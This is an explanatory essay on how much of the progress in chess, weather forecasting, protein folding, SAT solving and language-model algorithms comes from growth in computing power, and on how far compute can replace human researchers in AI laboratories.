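The computing power of chess programs grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 on the logarithmic scale. The line therefore predicts a gain of 242 × 0.14, or 34 points a year, close to the programs' actual average of 37.6. The table shows the line's predictions for other growth rates.

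| Computing power | Rating gain after ten years | Years to gain 500 points |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | Never |
| Growing 38% a year | 339 | 14.8 |
| Doubled at the start, then growing 38% a year | 412 | 12.6 |
| Growing twice as fast (90% a year) | 678 | 7.4 |

A one-off doubling of computing power only brings later results forward, in this case by about two years, while doubling its growth rate halves the time needed to reach a target, as with the ten-year research programme in the first section. So if the line is right, the rate of progress in chess was proportional to the growth rate of computing power, but far from proportional to the amount of it.

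### How much of the progress came from computing

Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the improvement in these fields. These percentages are the regressions' R², the share of the variation in performance that the fitted line accounts for. Treating them as the share of improvement caused by computing power is risky, because the line also captures any steady improvement in algorithms over the same years.

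To test whether a shared trend explained the results, they compared the changes from one data point to the next, which removes any such trend. The chess coefficient fell from 242 to 93 and was only weakly significant, and changes in computing accounted for just 3% of the variation. The Go result was much more robust. For weather, only the three-day forecast still showed a significant effect. This is a harsh test, since programmers may need years to exploit a new machine, but it makes the high percentages look much less reliable.

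The paper's main argument for causation comes from outside its regressions. Before NOAA buys a bigger computer, it checks whether its forecasts improve when a calculation runs for longer than the schedule normally allows. Organisations also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these machines, which they would hardly have done if computing didn't help. Both points show that computing improves performance, but not by how much.

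The oil result is the hardest to believe. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, this should have raised the success rate by 228 points, which is impossible because a success rate can't exceed 100%. The estimate makes sense only together with a second one, that success would have fallen by 14 points a year at constant computing power because the easy oil was running out. Computing and depletion both rose steadily over time, so their effects are very hard to separate. Four companies were to be studied, but two had too little data and Chevron's looked unreliable, which left only BP.

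Chess allows a better check, because the same program can play at different speeds. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) describes a 1970s experiment in which versions of the program Belle played one another. Each extra level of search added about 200 points up to a rating of 2000, and fewer after that. Each level required roughly six times the speed, so a tenfold increase in speed added about 257 points. For much stronger modern programs, doubling the number of processors added 30 to 60 points, or 100 to 200 per tenfold increase. At the historical growth rate of 38% a year, faster hardware would have added between 14 and 36 points a year. Hardware's direct share of the progress in chess could therefore range from under 40% to nearly all.

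Better software made a large difference at times. By 2013 the best chess program was 256 points stronger than the best of 2006 on the same number of processors, although most of that gain came in a single jump. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a finding that a modern program running on one 1994 desktop computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion. By contrast, Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat him, examined 200 million positions a second.

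### Rating points, days and per cent error

The finding that linear gains need exponential computing depends partly on the rating scale. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, point out that an Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of a player's strength, where a player with twice an opponent's strength has two-to-one odds of winning. A rating that rises by 242 points per tenfold increase in computing therefore means that strength grows as computing to the power 242/400, or about 0.6.

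In their own experiments, they trained AI agents to play Connect Four and Pentago. In both games, playing strength grew as compute to the power of 0.55 until the agents approached perfect play. In the board game Hex, according to *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the games. Those are odds of two to one, so the exponent is 1 and the level of strength is proportional to the level of compute. A fit to the ratings from the same experiments gives an exponent of about 1.3. On the Elo scale, the same agents would look like another case in which compute grows exponentially while strength rises linearly.

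Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws to their measures of performance. These fit about as well as the logarithmic lines, and better for Go. The exponents run from 0.02 to 0.11, so doubling computing power improves performance by 1% to 8%. For chess and Go, the exponent means little because Elo ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would make the exponent smaller without changing any prediction about who wins.

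Meteorologists often measure progress in days instead of degrees, and by this measure too, progress needs exponential growth in computing. The fitted lines imply that, starting from roughly its 2017 level, NOAA needs about 15 times as much computing for its four-day forecast to become as good as its three-day forecast, and about 40 times as much for its five-day forecast to match the four-day one. At NOAA's usual growth rate, this takes six to nine years, which is slightly faster than the rule of thumb that forecasts gain a day per decade.

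Progress looks slower when measured by percentage error. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, found that the error of image-recognition systems fell as a power of compute, and that halving it took about 500 times as much compute (with a confidence interval of roughly 130 to 15,000). Going from 20% error to 10% therefore takes the same factor as going from 2% to 1%. The second improvement is only a tenth as large in percentage points, so progress measured that way seems to be coming to a stop, even though each 500-fold increase in compute still halves the error.

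The choice between such scales can reverse a forecast. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed and who gains only from better hardware and algorithms. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, the gap between them eventually closes. If the measure rises with the logarithm of compute and has no limit, the gap widens forever. The paper gives the example of two software engineers. One wants to hand over ever longer tasks, while the other wants fewer errors in tasks of a fixed length and will eventually stop caring which model to use.

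Grace observes that when progress slows on one measure, it always accelerates on another. For questions about self-improvement, she suggests measuring output on the same scale as input. A claim that research becomes k times faster is about time, so the most relevant figure is how long a given improvement takes. On the chess line, starting with twice the computing power shortens a 14.8-year programme by 15%, whereas a proportional speedup would halve it.

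### AlphaFold and learned weather forecasts

A fitted line describes the methods people used during the years the data cover, and in two of the five fields a new method has since departed from the trend.

For about a decade, the best programs at CASP scored around 40 on the hardest proteins. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold raised that to almost 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. Both are among the five data points in the protein regression, so the slope of 6.7 reflects both better methods and more computing. Thompson and colleagues searched about 200 papers and found only those five with usable computing figures.

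Their appendix comes much closer to isolating the effect of computing. The Rosetta@home project, which runs calculations on volunteers' computers, gave one method, Rosetta, increasing amounts of computing. According to the regression table, each tenfold increase added 0.3 points for the hardest proteins and 0.8 for those of medium difficulty. The paper's text gives 3% and 8%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. Even at 3 points per tenfold increase, Rosetta would have needed about 5 × 10¹⁵ times as much computing to get from 40 points to 87.

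Rosetta searches for the shape in which a protein has the least energy. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured, along with the sequences of related proteins. DeepMind trained it for about eleven days on 128 cores of its TPU v3 chips. At the chips' peak speed, that training would have used nearly 10²² FLOP, a few per cent of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 around the same time. The trained network takes about a minute on one GPU to predict the structure of a medium-sized protein, plus the time to look up related sequences.

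Hardware still mattered. In 2006, 10²² FLOP would have occupied the world's fastest supercomputer for about a year. Cheaper computing made AlphaFold 2 affordable, but nobody could have used the growth of computing to predict when its jump in accuracy would come or how large it would be.

Weather forecasting changed in a similar way. DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, learned from 39 years of past weather instead of solving equations for the physics of the atmosphere. Training took about four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips, or roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP if the chips ran at peak speed. The trained model produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. In February 2025 the European forecasting centre, ECMWF, put its own learned model into operation alongside its physical one. The centre says the new model is up to 20% better on some measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy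 per forecast.

NOAA followed in December 2025 with a model based on GraphCast. The agency says a forecast takes 0.3% of the computing its conventional model needs. On the old regression line, a cut that large would make three-day temperature forecasts worse by about 0.8 °F. NOAA instead reported better forecasts of large-scale weather, but worse forecasts of hurricane strength.

These savings apply to running the learned models. ECMWF produced the 39 years of training data by feeding old observations through its physical model on a supercomputer, and the learned models still start each forecast from conditions that a physical model helped to estimate. The new method needs little computing partly because forecasters had already done decades of heavy computing.

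### Can hardware and algorithms be separated?

People have long tried to work out how much progress comes from faster machines and how much from better programs. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes the US president's science advisers, who wrote in 2010 that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from processor speed. Their best-known example was a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

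Grace's estimate was more modest. She looked at logic problems, board games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, industrial planning and machine learning. She found that algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as hardware, or between a third and a half of the total improvement. She warned that people tend to report on the algorithms that improved fastest, which probably explains cases like the planning problem. Her survey predates nearly all of modern AI, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

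Her estimates often came from subtracting the likely effect of hardware from total progress. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, instead ran an experiment on SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to make a long logical formula true. This task comes up in checking chip designs, among other things. They ran three old solvers and three new ones on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved.

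| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

The new solvers on the old computer did slightly better than the old solvers on the new one. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms were at least as important as hardware, though the two groups tie at 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one solver in the group solved.

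New hardware alone added 27 problems and new solvers alone added 41, but together they added 138. About half of the improvement came from combining them, so hardware's share depends on which upgrade comes first. Hardware contributes 27 of the 138 problems (20%) if it is upgraded before the solvers, and 97 (70%) if it is upgraded after them. Both calculations are correct, and more data would not settle which one to use.

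The results for individual solvers suggest why. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one, so twenty years of hardware progress barely helped it. MapleSat, which won the 2019 competition, solved 77 on the old computer and 195 on the new one. Its weak result on the old computer surprised the researchers, who suspect that its designers had tuned it to modern hardware.

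Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that they face the same difficulty. They count the algorithm changes needed to exploit a bigger computer as part of computing's contribution. This choice is reasonable, but it means a forecaster can't use their range of 49% to 94% to predict what would happen if computers improved and algorithms did not.

Computer chess also shows that finding better algorithms depends on hardware. The developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, test a proposed change by playing the new version against the old in thousands of games on volunteers' computers. Most successful changes are worth only a few Elo points, too little to detect in a few hundred games. With slower machines, the developers could test fewer ideas and would miss many of the small improvements that make up most of their progress.

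## Training algorithms: does their improvement depend on more hardware?

Language models, like chess programs, have improved through better algorithms as well as bigger computers. But the most important of these algorithms seem to save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, so part of what researchers record as algorithmic progress probably comes from growing compute. If the share saved were the same in every run, algorithmic progress could continue after hardware growth slowed.

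### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

The cleanest way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to test old and new methods side by side, as Fichte and colleagues did with SAT solvers. This is expensive for language models, so most estimates come from statistical analyses of published models.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They compared the models' loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. The loss falls as developers increase the number of parameters N (the numbers that training adjusts) and the amount of training text D:

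loss = a/N^p + b/D^q

The constants a, b, p and q come from fitting the equation to the data. To include algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective values that grow by a fixed percentage every year, so a newer model performs like an older one with more parameters and text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the growth rates of the two effective values add up to the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

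This method gives an efficiency doubling time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold gain per year, which later papers usually round to threefold. The ten best-fitting versions of the equation gave a doubling time of 7.8 months, which compounds to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it contributed more to effective compute than algorithms did.

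Nobody has observed the 22,000-fold gain directly. Ho and colleagues warn that it comes from extending a trend, and that their data don't show that a tiny model trained with today's methods could match a much larger one.

The equation also assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time. If laboratories with more compute also have better algorithms, the equation attributes some of the benefit of those algorithms to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. If they have worse algorithms, it overestimates progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that, because of this bias, the true rate of progress could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

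### Why the estimates differ

Most later estimates are higher. In the same essay, Epoch AI's best guess is a tenfold gain per year for all training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold gain per year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

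| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | Range given | Compute needed halves every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (with updated data) | 7.6 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 3-fold | 2 to 40 | 7.6 months |
| Epoch AI, statistical model | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 4.6 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 3.6 months |
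| MIRI, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | | 3 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60-fold | | 2 months |

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, brought a one-time gain of roughly tenfold on some benchmarks. An estimate that includes post-training should therefore be higher than one for pre-training alone. But companies publish so little about the compute they use for post-training that nobody can calculate a reliable trend.

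MIRI's figures describe how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each score on an index of benchmarks, MIRI tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach it, then measured how fast that minimum fell. The median decline across scores was 16-fold a year. The 60-fold figure is an average across scores, with subjective weights.

Developers can catch up by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But the larger model had to exist first, and most estimates leave out the compute used to train it. Distillation also does little to help a laboratory build the most capable model yet.

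The choice of benchmark can change the measured saving in compute by orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines smaller models taught by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The saving in pre-training compute was several-fold on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but at least a hundredfold on MATH, a set of competition problems.

Comparisons between a few models can also produce absurd rates of efficiency improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency rose fivefold every month, it would rise 244 million-fold in a year.

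A threefold improvement a year is therefore a reasonable estimate for pre-training algorithms up to 2023. Tenfold is plausible for all training today, but the evidence for it is poor. MIRI's figures are more useful for predicting how soon competitors can copy a model than for predicting how fast the best models will improve.

The falling price of using models offers a rough cross-check. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, quotes a study of open models, which anyone can download and offer as a service. The study found that efficiency improved about threefold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. For example, if the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 4.5-fold in a year and computing becomes 1.5 times cheaper, better algorithms account for the remaining factor of three. The essay also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,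 whose guess is about fourfold.

But prices reflect the cost of running a model, not of training it. A small model trained for longer than usual is cheap to run but may have taken more compute to train. So the agreement on roughly threefold is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Removing one improvement at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern language model with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

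The model was a Transformer, the design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all language models now use. The table shows how much compute each newer component saved.

| Newer component | Older component | Compute saved, as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each processing step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a method for adjusting the parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
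| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Newer schedule for the size of the adjustments | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

The savings from separate improvements don't simply multiply. Separate tests of four changes made since 2017 implied a combined saving of a factor of 3.55, but together the changes saved only a factor of 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old part fits badly into a system designed around newer ones, so removing a single improvement does more damage than leaving out all of them.

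They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before 2017. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. Adding published estimates for other improvements, including better data, raises the total gain to about 76-fold. That is only about 1.5-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, and it leaves a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with compute

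The explanation may be that the improvement is harder to see in small models. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's lead grew with compute. After they subtracted the loss that no model can avoid, the remaining loss scaled as compute to the power of −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the Transformer.

A Transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72, to match an LSTM that uses compute C. The saving therefore grows as C^0.28, nearly doubling with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. It was 7.9-fold at a high loss and 29-fold at a lower one, and it would have been about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels.

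The savings also grew with scale when developers changed how they divided compute between larger models and more training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from published formulas. They assumed that developers had followed the 2020 advice, but for many models nobody outside the laboratories knows whether they did.

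When the results are extrapolated to 10²² FLOP, about the level used for 2023, the switch to Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, and the better division of compute reduces it by a factor of 3.7. All other changes contribute a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The first two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. By contrast, replacing the Transformer's newer components with those of 2017 barely changed the scaling exponent, so those components save about the same share of compute at any scale.

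Cunningham and colleagues report a gain of 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. The revised version of the paper gives 2.1-fold for large models, which is still well above the gain for small ones.

The weak point is the extrapolation, because the largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters and the result for 2023 extends the fitted lines across several orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. The yearly rate varies less, from about 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold. LSTMs might also do better at larger sizes with more careful tuning, which few researchers have attempted.

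### How much of algorithmic progress is growing compute?

For a developer with a small, fixed budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the discoveries made since the LSTM may have produced only about a 20-fold gain. The remaining factor of 168 (the total gain of 3,360 divided by 20) is available only to developers with far larger budgets. On a logarithmic scale, the discoveries contributed 37% of the total gain and the growth of compute contributed 63%.

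As with the SAT solvers, this split depends on which change is counted first. A developer who kept the LSTM and only bought more compute would have gained no algorithmic efficiency. Hardware growth made the Transformer more valuable, but the gain also required its invention.

Measured algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a laboratory makes no new discoveries and uses the same modern Transformer every year, increasing only its training compute. Its algorithmic efficiency relative to the LSTM rises by about 63% a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. The gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two, which comes from activating only part of the network for each piece of text.

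This dependence makes it more plausible that effective compute's growth rate is proportional to that of training compute. Gundlach and colleagues assume that training compute has grown 4.1-fold a year. If that growth slowed to half the rate, a doubling every year, while algorithmic efficiency kept improving 2.1-fold a year, the growth rate of effective compute would fall by 33%. But if 63% of the growth in efficiency depends on compute, efficiency would improve only about 1.7-fold a year, and the growth rate of effective compute would fall by 44%. These figures are rough, but the second is close to the 50% fall that would occur under strict proportionality.

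Finding the best algorithms may also require compute. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and test. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. A laboratory without enough compute could therefore adopt ideas that fail at large scale and discard some that would work.

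### Progress on fixed hardware

Small models have nevertheless improved far more than 1.5-fold a year on some measures. The cost of matching GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The target stayed the same, so developers didn't need ever larger training runs to reach it.

GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't have contributed. The other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues counted save a factor of about ten at 2023 compute levels, which leaves a factor of 70 unexplained.

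Part of the gap may arise because Cunningham and colleagues measured the 700-fold fall by training time, which also drops when better software keeps a chip's circuits busier, even if the number of operations stays the same. Better data probably contributes too. Gundlach and colleagues did not test its effect, and Epoch AI suspects it accounts for most of the progress in training. Models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale.

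Progress has been even faster in public contests. In the best known, the NanoGPT speedrun, participants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The program they started from in 2024 took 45 minutes. A year later, the record was under three minutes, more than 15 times faster on the same kind of hardware.

Cunningham and colleagues report that contestants said each further 1% gain in speed took about $2,500 worth of human work. Doubling the speed would take about 70 such gains and, at that price, cost around $175,000, a trivial amount for an AI laboratory. The price will probably rise, because the easiest improvements usually come first.

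The contest is good evidence that people can improve algorithms without more hardware, but much weaker evidence of how fast algorithms for large models will improve. The starting program left plenty of room for improvement, and contestants can tune every detail to a single target. Their tests also take only minutes, an advantage that developers of large models lack. One machine can complete 32 runs a day at 45 minutes each, or 480 at three minutes each, so every improvement that shortens the runs lets contestants test more ideas on the same machine. A laboratory doesn't get this benefit if it uses better algorithms to train larger models instead of finishing sooner.

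Cunningham and colleagues give another reason why the dependence on scale may not be permanent. Compute was growing so fast that researchers had little reason to look for methods that would make ever better use of a fixed amount of it, which may be why the algorithms they found work best in large training runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would look harder for such methods, as academic groups with small budgets already do to some extent.

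Labs with less compute provide a partial test. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, developed several methods that save compute, and Epoch AI estimates that it trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for its comparable model, o1. But the figure for o1 is speculative, and R1 came after o1. Epoch AI points out that many of the most notable inventions, including modern Transformer-based language models and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute. Having less compute may encourage labs to use it more efficiently, but so far it has not led to faster progress.

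### The return to research

None of these estimates shows how much *research* it took to make algorithms better. Cunningham and colleagues calculate this as the return to research:

return to research = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Research effort combines human researchers, experimental compute and the compute that AI systems use to do research. Its growth rate is the average of the three inputs' growth rates, weighted by what laboratories spend on each. In the equation for producing ideas, the return to research equals λ/β if efficiency grows at a steady rate.

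Growth rates here are natural logarithms of annual factors, so a quantity that triples every year grows at a rate of ln 3, or about 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold figure from Ho and colleagues for algorithmic efficiency. For research effort, they note that staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and that the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. They settle on threefold for effort as well, which gives

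ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

Each doubling of research effort has therefore come with about one doubling of algorithmic efficiency. The two growth rates look proportional, though they would also look proportional if each doubling of effort had consistently come with half a doubling of efficiency, or with two.

Even with a ratio of 1, a fixed research budget can't keep efficiency tripling every year. If λ and β are both 1 and effort stays constant, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount each year. Starting from a level of 1 and an initial growth rate of ln 3 per year, efficiency reaches 2.1 after one year, 3.2 after two and 4.3 after three. If effort had kept tripling each year, efficiency would have reached 3, 9 and 27.

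The value of 1 is fragile because both growth rates are uncertain. The table shows how the return changes with them.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Return if research effort triples every year | Return if research effort grows fivefold every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 2.1-fold (large models, Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.00 | 0.68 |
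| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 2.10 | 1.43 |

Effort may well have begun to grow faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that AI systems use for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The effect on total effort depends on how much OpenAI spends on this use, which it has not disclosed. If this use accounts for 10% of research spending and grows 100-fold in a year while the other inputs triple, effort grows about 4.3-fold. If efficiency still triples, the return falls to 0.76.

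The two growth rates also come from different periods. The threefold gain in efficiency covers 2012 to 2023, while most of the figures for staff and chips are for the years since 2022. If effort grew more slowly in the 2010s, the return in those years was higher than 1.

The dependence on scale is a more serious problem, because the ratio counts all the growth in efficiency as a return to research, and part of that growth may have come from using existing inventions in larger training runs. If so, the true return to research is lower than the ratio suggests. The ratio also can't show whether extra researchers or extra experimental compute produced the gains, because laboratories increased both at nearly the same rate.

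## AI laboratories: how far compute and researchers replace each other

The rule of proportionality is about hardware alone, so it matters whether more chips or more researchers produced these gains. If a laboratory can't make good use of extra compute without extra staff, faster hardware alone will do little to speed up its research. The size of the speedup depends on what laboratories use compute for and how well compute can replace researchers.

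### How laboratories divide their compute

In September 2024, OpenAI gave investors figures for its spending that year, which journalists later saw. They included $3 billion on compute for training, $1.8 billion on compute for running its models, and $1 billion on research compute. The $1 billion was only part of the cost of research compute, because OpenAI spread that cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed a period of two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion and the total for research and development compute, including training, $5 billion.

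Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs behind OpenAI's released models. GPT-4.5's run was by far the largest, using between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. With 60,000 chips rented for 120 days at $2 per chip per hour, it would have cost about $350 million. All the final runs cost roughly $500 million, or 10% of the research and development total.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeated the calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026.

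| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share for final training runs | Other spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

A company behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what already works. Z.ai doesn't fit this idea. MiniMax does, but its share depends heavily on a guess about one video model, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to 12.2%.

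The remaining spending covers experiments, models that the companies never released, and the production of artificial training data. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix them. If final runs use the chips twice as efficiently as everything else, spending 10% of the money on them pays for 18% of the calculations. Even so, these companies use most of their research and development compute to find out what to train.

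### What researchers say holds them back

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. The company would then have 900 times as much labour, but its compute for training and experiments would keep growing at the usual rate.

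The researchers guessed that AI would progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. Most of them said the main obstacle was the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so having more people to think them up would not help much.

The researchers disagreed about how much more the copies could achieve with the same chips. Some expected large gains because the copies would avoid subtle mistakes, stop hopeless experiments early and choose more informative ones. Others thought that people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits further improvement. Small experiments would benefit most, since writing the code often takes longer than running it. But some methods work only in large models. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which helped GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

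Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* takes the stronger position that laboratories are constrained by a shortage of computing power for experiments, not of researchers. The interviews support the claim about computing power better than the claim about researchers, because even the lowest guess was that extra labour would double the pace. They are also weak evidence, since the interviewers found all five people through their own professional networks and the scenario was far outside anyone's experience.

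### The constant-elasticity function

Economists usually describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

F = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute, H is the number of researchers, and F is the research effort they produce together. F replaces E in the equation for producing ideas. The weight γ (gamma) sets the relative importance of compute. If the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is below 1, the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one holds back the other; if it is above 1, they are substitutes. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × H^(1−γ).

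Suppose compute and researchers both start at 1 and have equal weight, and compute rises tenfold while the number of researchers stays the same. If σ is 0.7, ρ is −0.43, and 10 to that power is 0.37. The average of 0.37 and 1 is 0.69, and raising that to the power of 1/ρ, or −2.33, gives 2.4, so ten times the compute produces 2.4 times the research effort. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

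| Compute, with the same researchers | Research effort at σ = 0.7 | Research effort at σ = 1 | Research effort at σ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10 times as much | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times as much | 3.7 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000 times as much | 4.5 | 32 | 323 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

None of these values of σ makes research speed up in proportion to the first tenfold increase in compute. If λ is 1, ten times the compute shortens a ten-year programme to 4.2, 3.2 or 2.2 years, depending on σ, whereas a proportional speed-up would shorten it to one year. At σ = 2.5, each further tenfold increase in compute brings a gain closer to tenfold, because compute gradually replaces researchers. At σ = 0.7, research effort can never rise more than fivefold, however cheap computing becomes.

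The first row shows why everyday experience is little help in estimating σ. A laboratory that gets 10% more compute gains about 5% in research effort in all three cases. The results differ noticeably only after the balance between compute and researchers has changed a great deal.

With equal weights, compute and researchers are interchangeable in the formula, so the table also applies to ten times the researchers with fixed compute. The formula can therefore convert the interview answers into values of σ. If 900 times the labour doubles the pace of research, σ is about 0.5, and if it makes research 20 times as fast, σ is about 0.93. By this rough conversion, all five researchers' answers imply that compute and labour are complements.

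### What 27 observations show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from what laboratories bought. If a laboratory keeps its costs as low as it can, the function implies that

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r),

where w is the wage of a researcher and r is the price of compute. The elasticity is thus the slope of a line that relates compute per employee to the relative price of labour.

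Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. A laboratory with σ = 0.7 buys 62% more compute per employee, so compute's share of its budget falls. At σ = 1 it buys twice as much, and the share stays the same. At σ = 2.58 it buys six times as much, and the share rises.

Whitfill and Wu collected yearly figures for DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They report 27 observations, although one per laboratory per year would give only 25. Employee counts come from the data company PitchBook and include staff who do no research. The best wage data come from the financial accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI, and the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. They based the price of compute on the cost of renting the chips that each laboratory was probably using that year.

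With compute as the input, they estimate σ at 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

They also tried a second version, because researchers who work on larger models may need larger experiments. In this version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments whose size is a fixed fraction of the laboratory's largest training runs. The number a laboratory can afford is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute, T. The equation becomes

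ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T.

The estimate of σ is now −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, compute and researchers are perfect complements, which means each experiment needs a fixed amount of a researcher's time, and more of either input is useless without more of the other.

The next table shows both estimates under different conditions, with standard errors in brackets.

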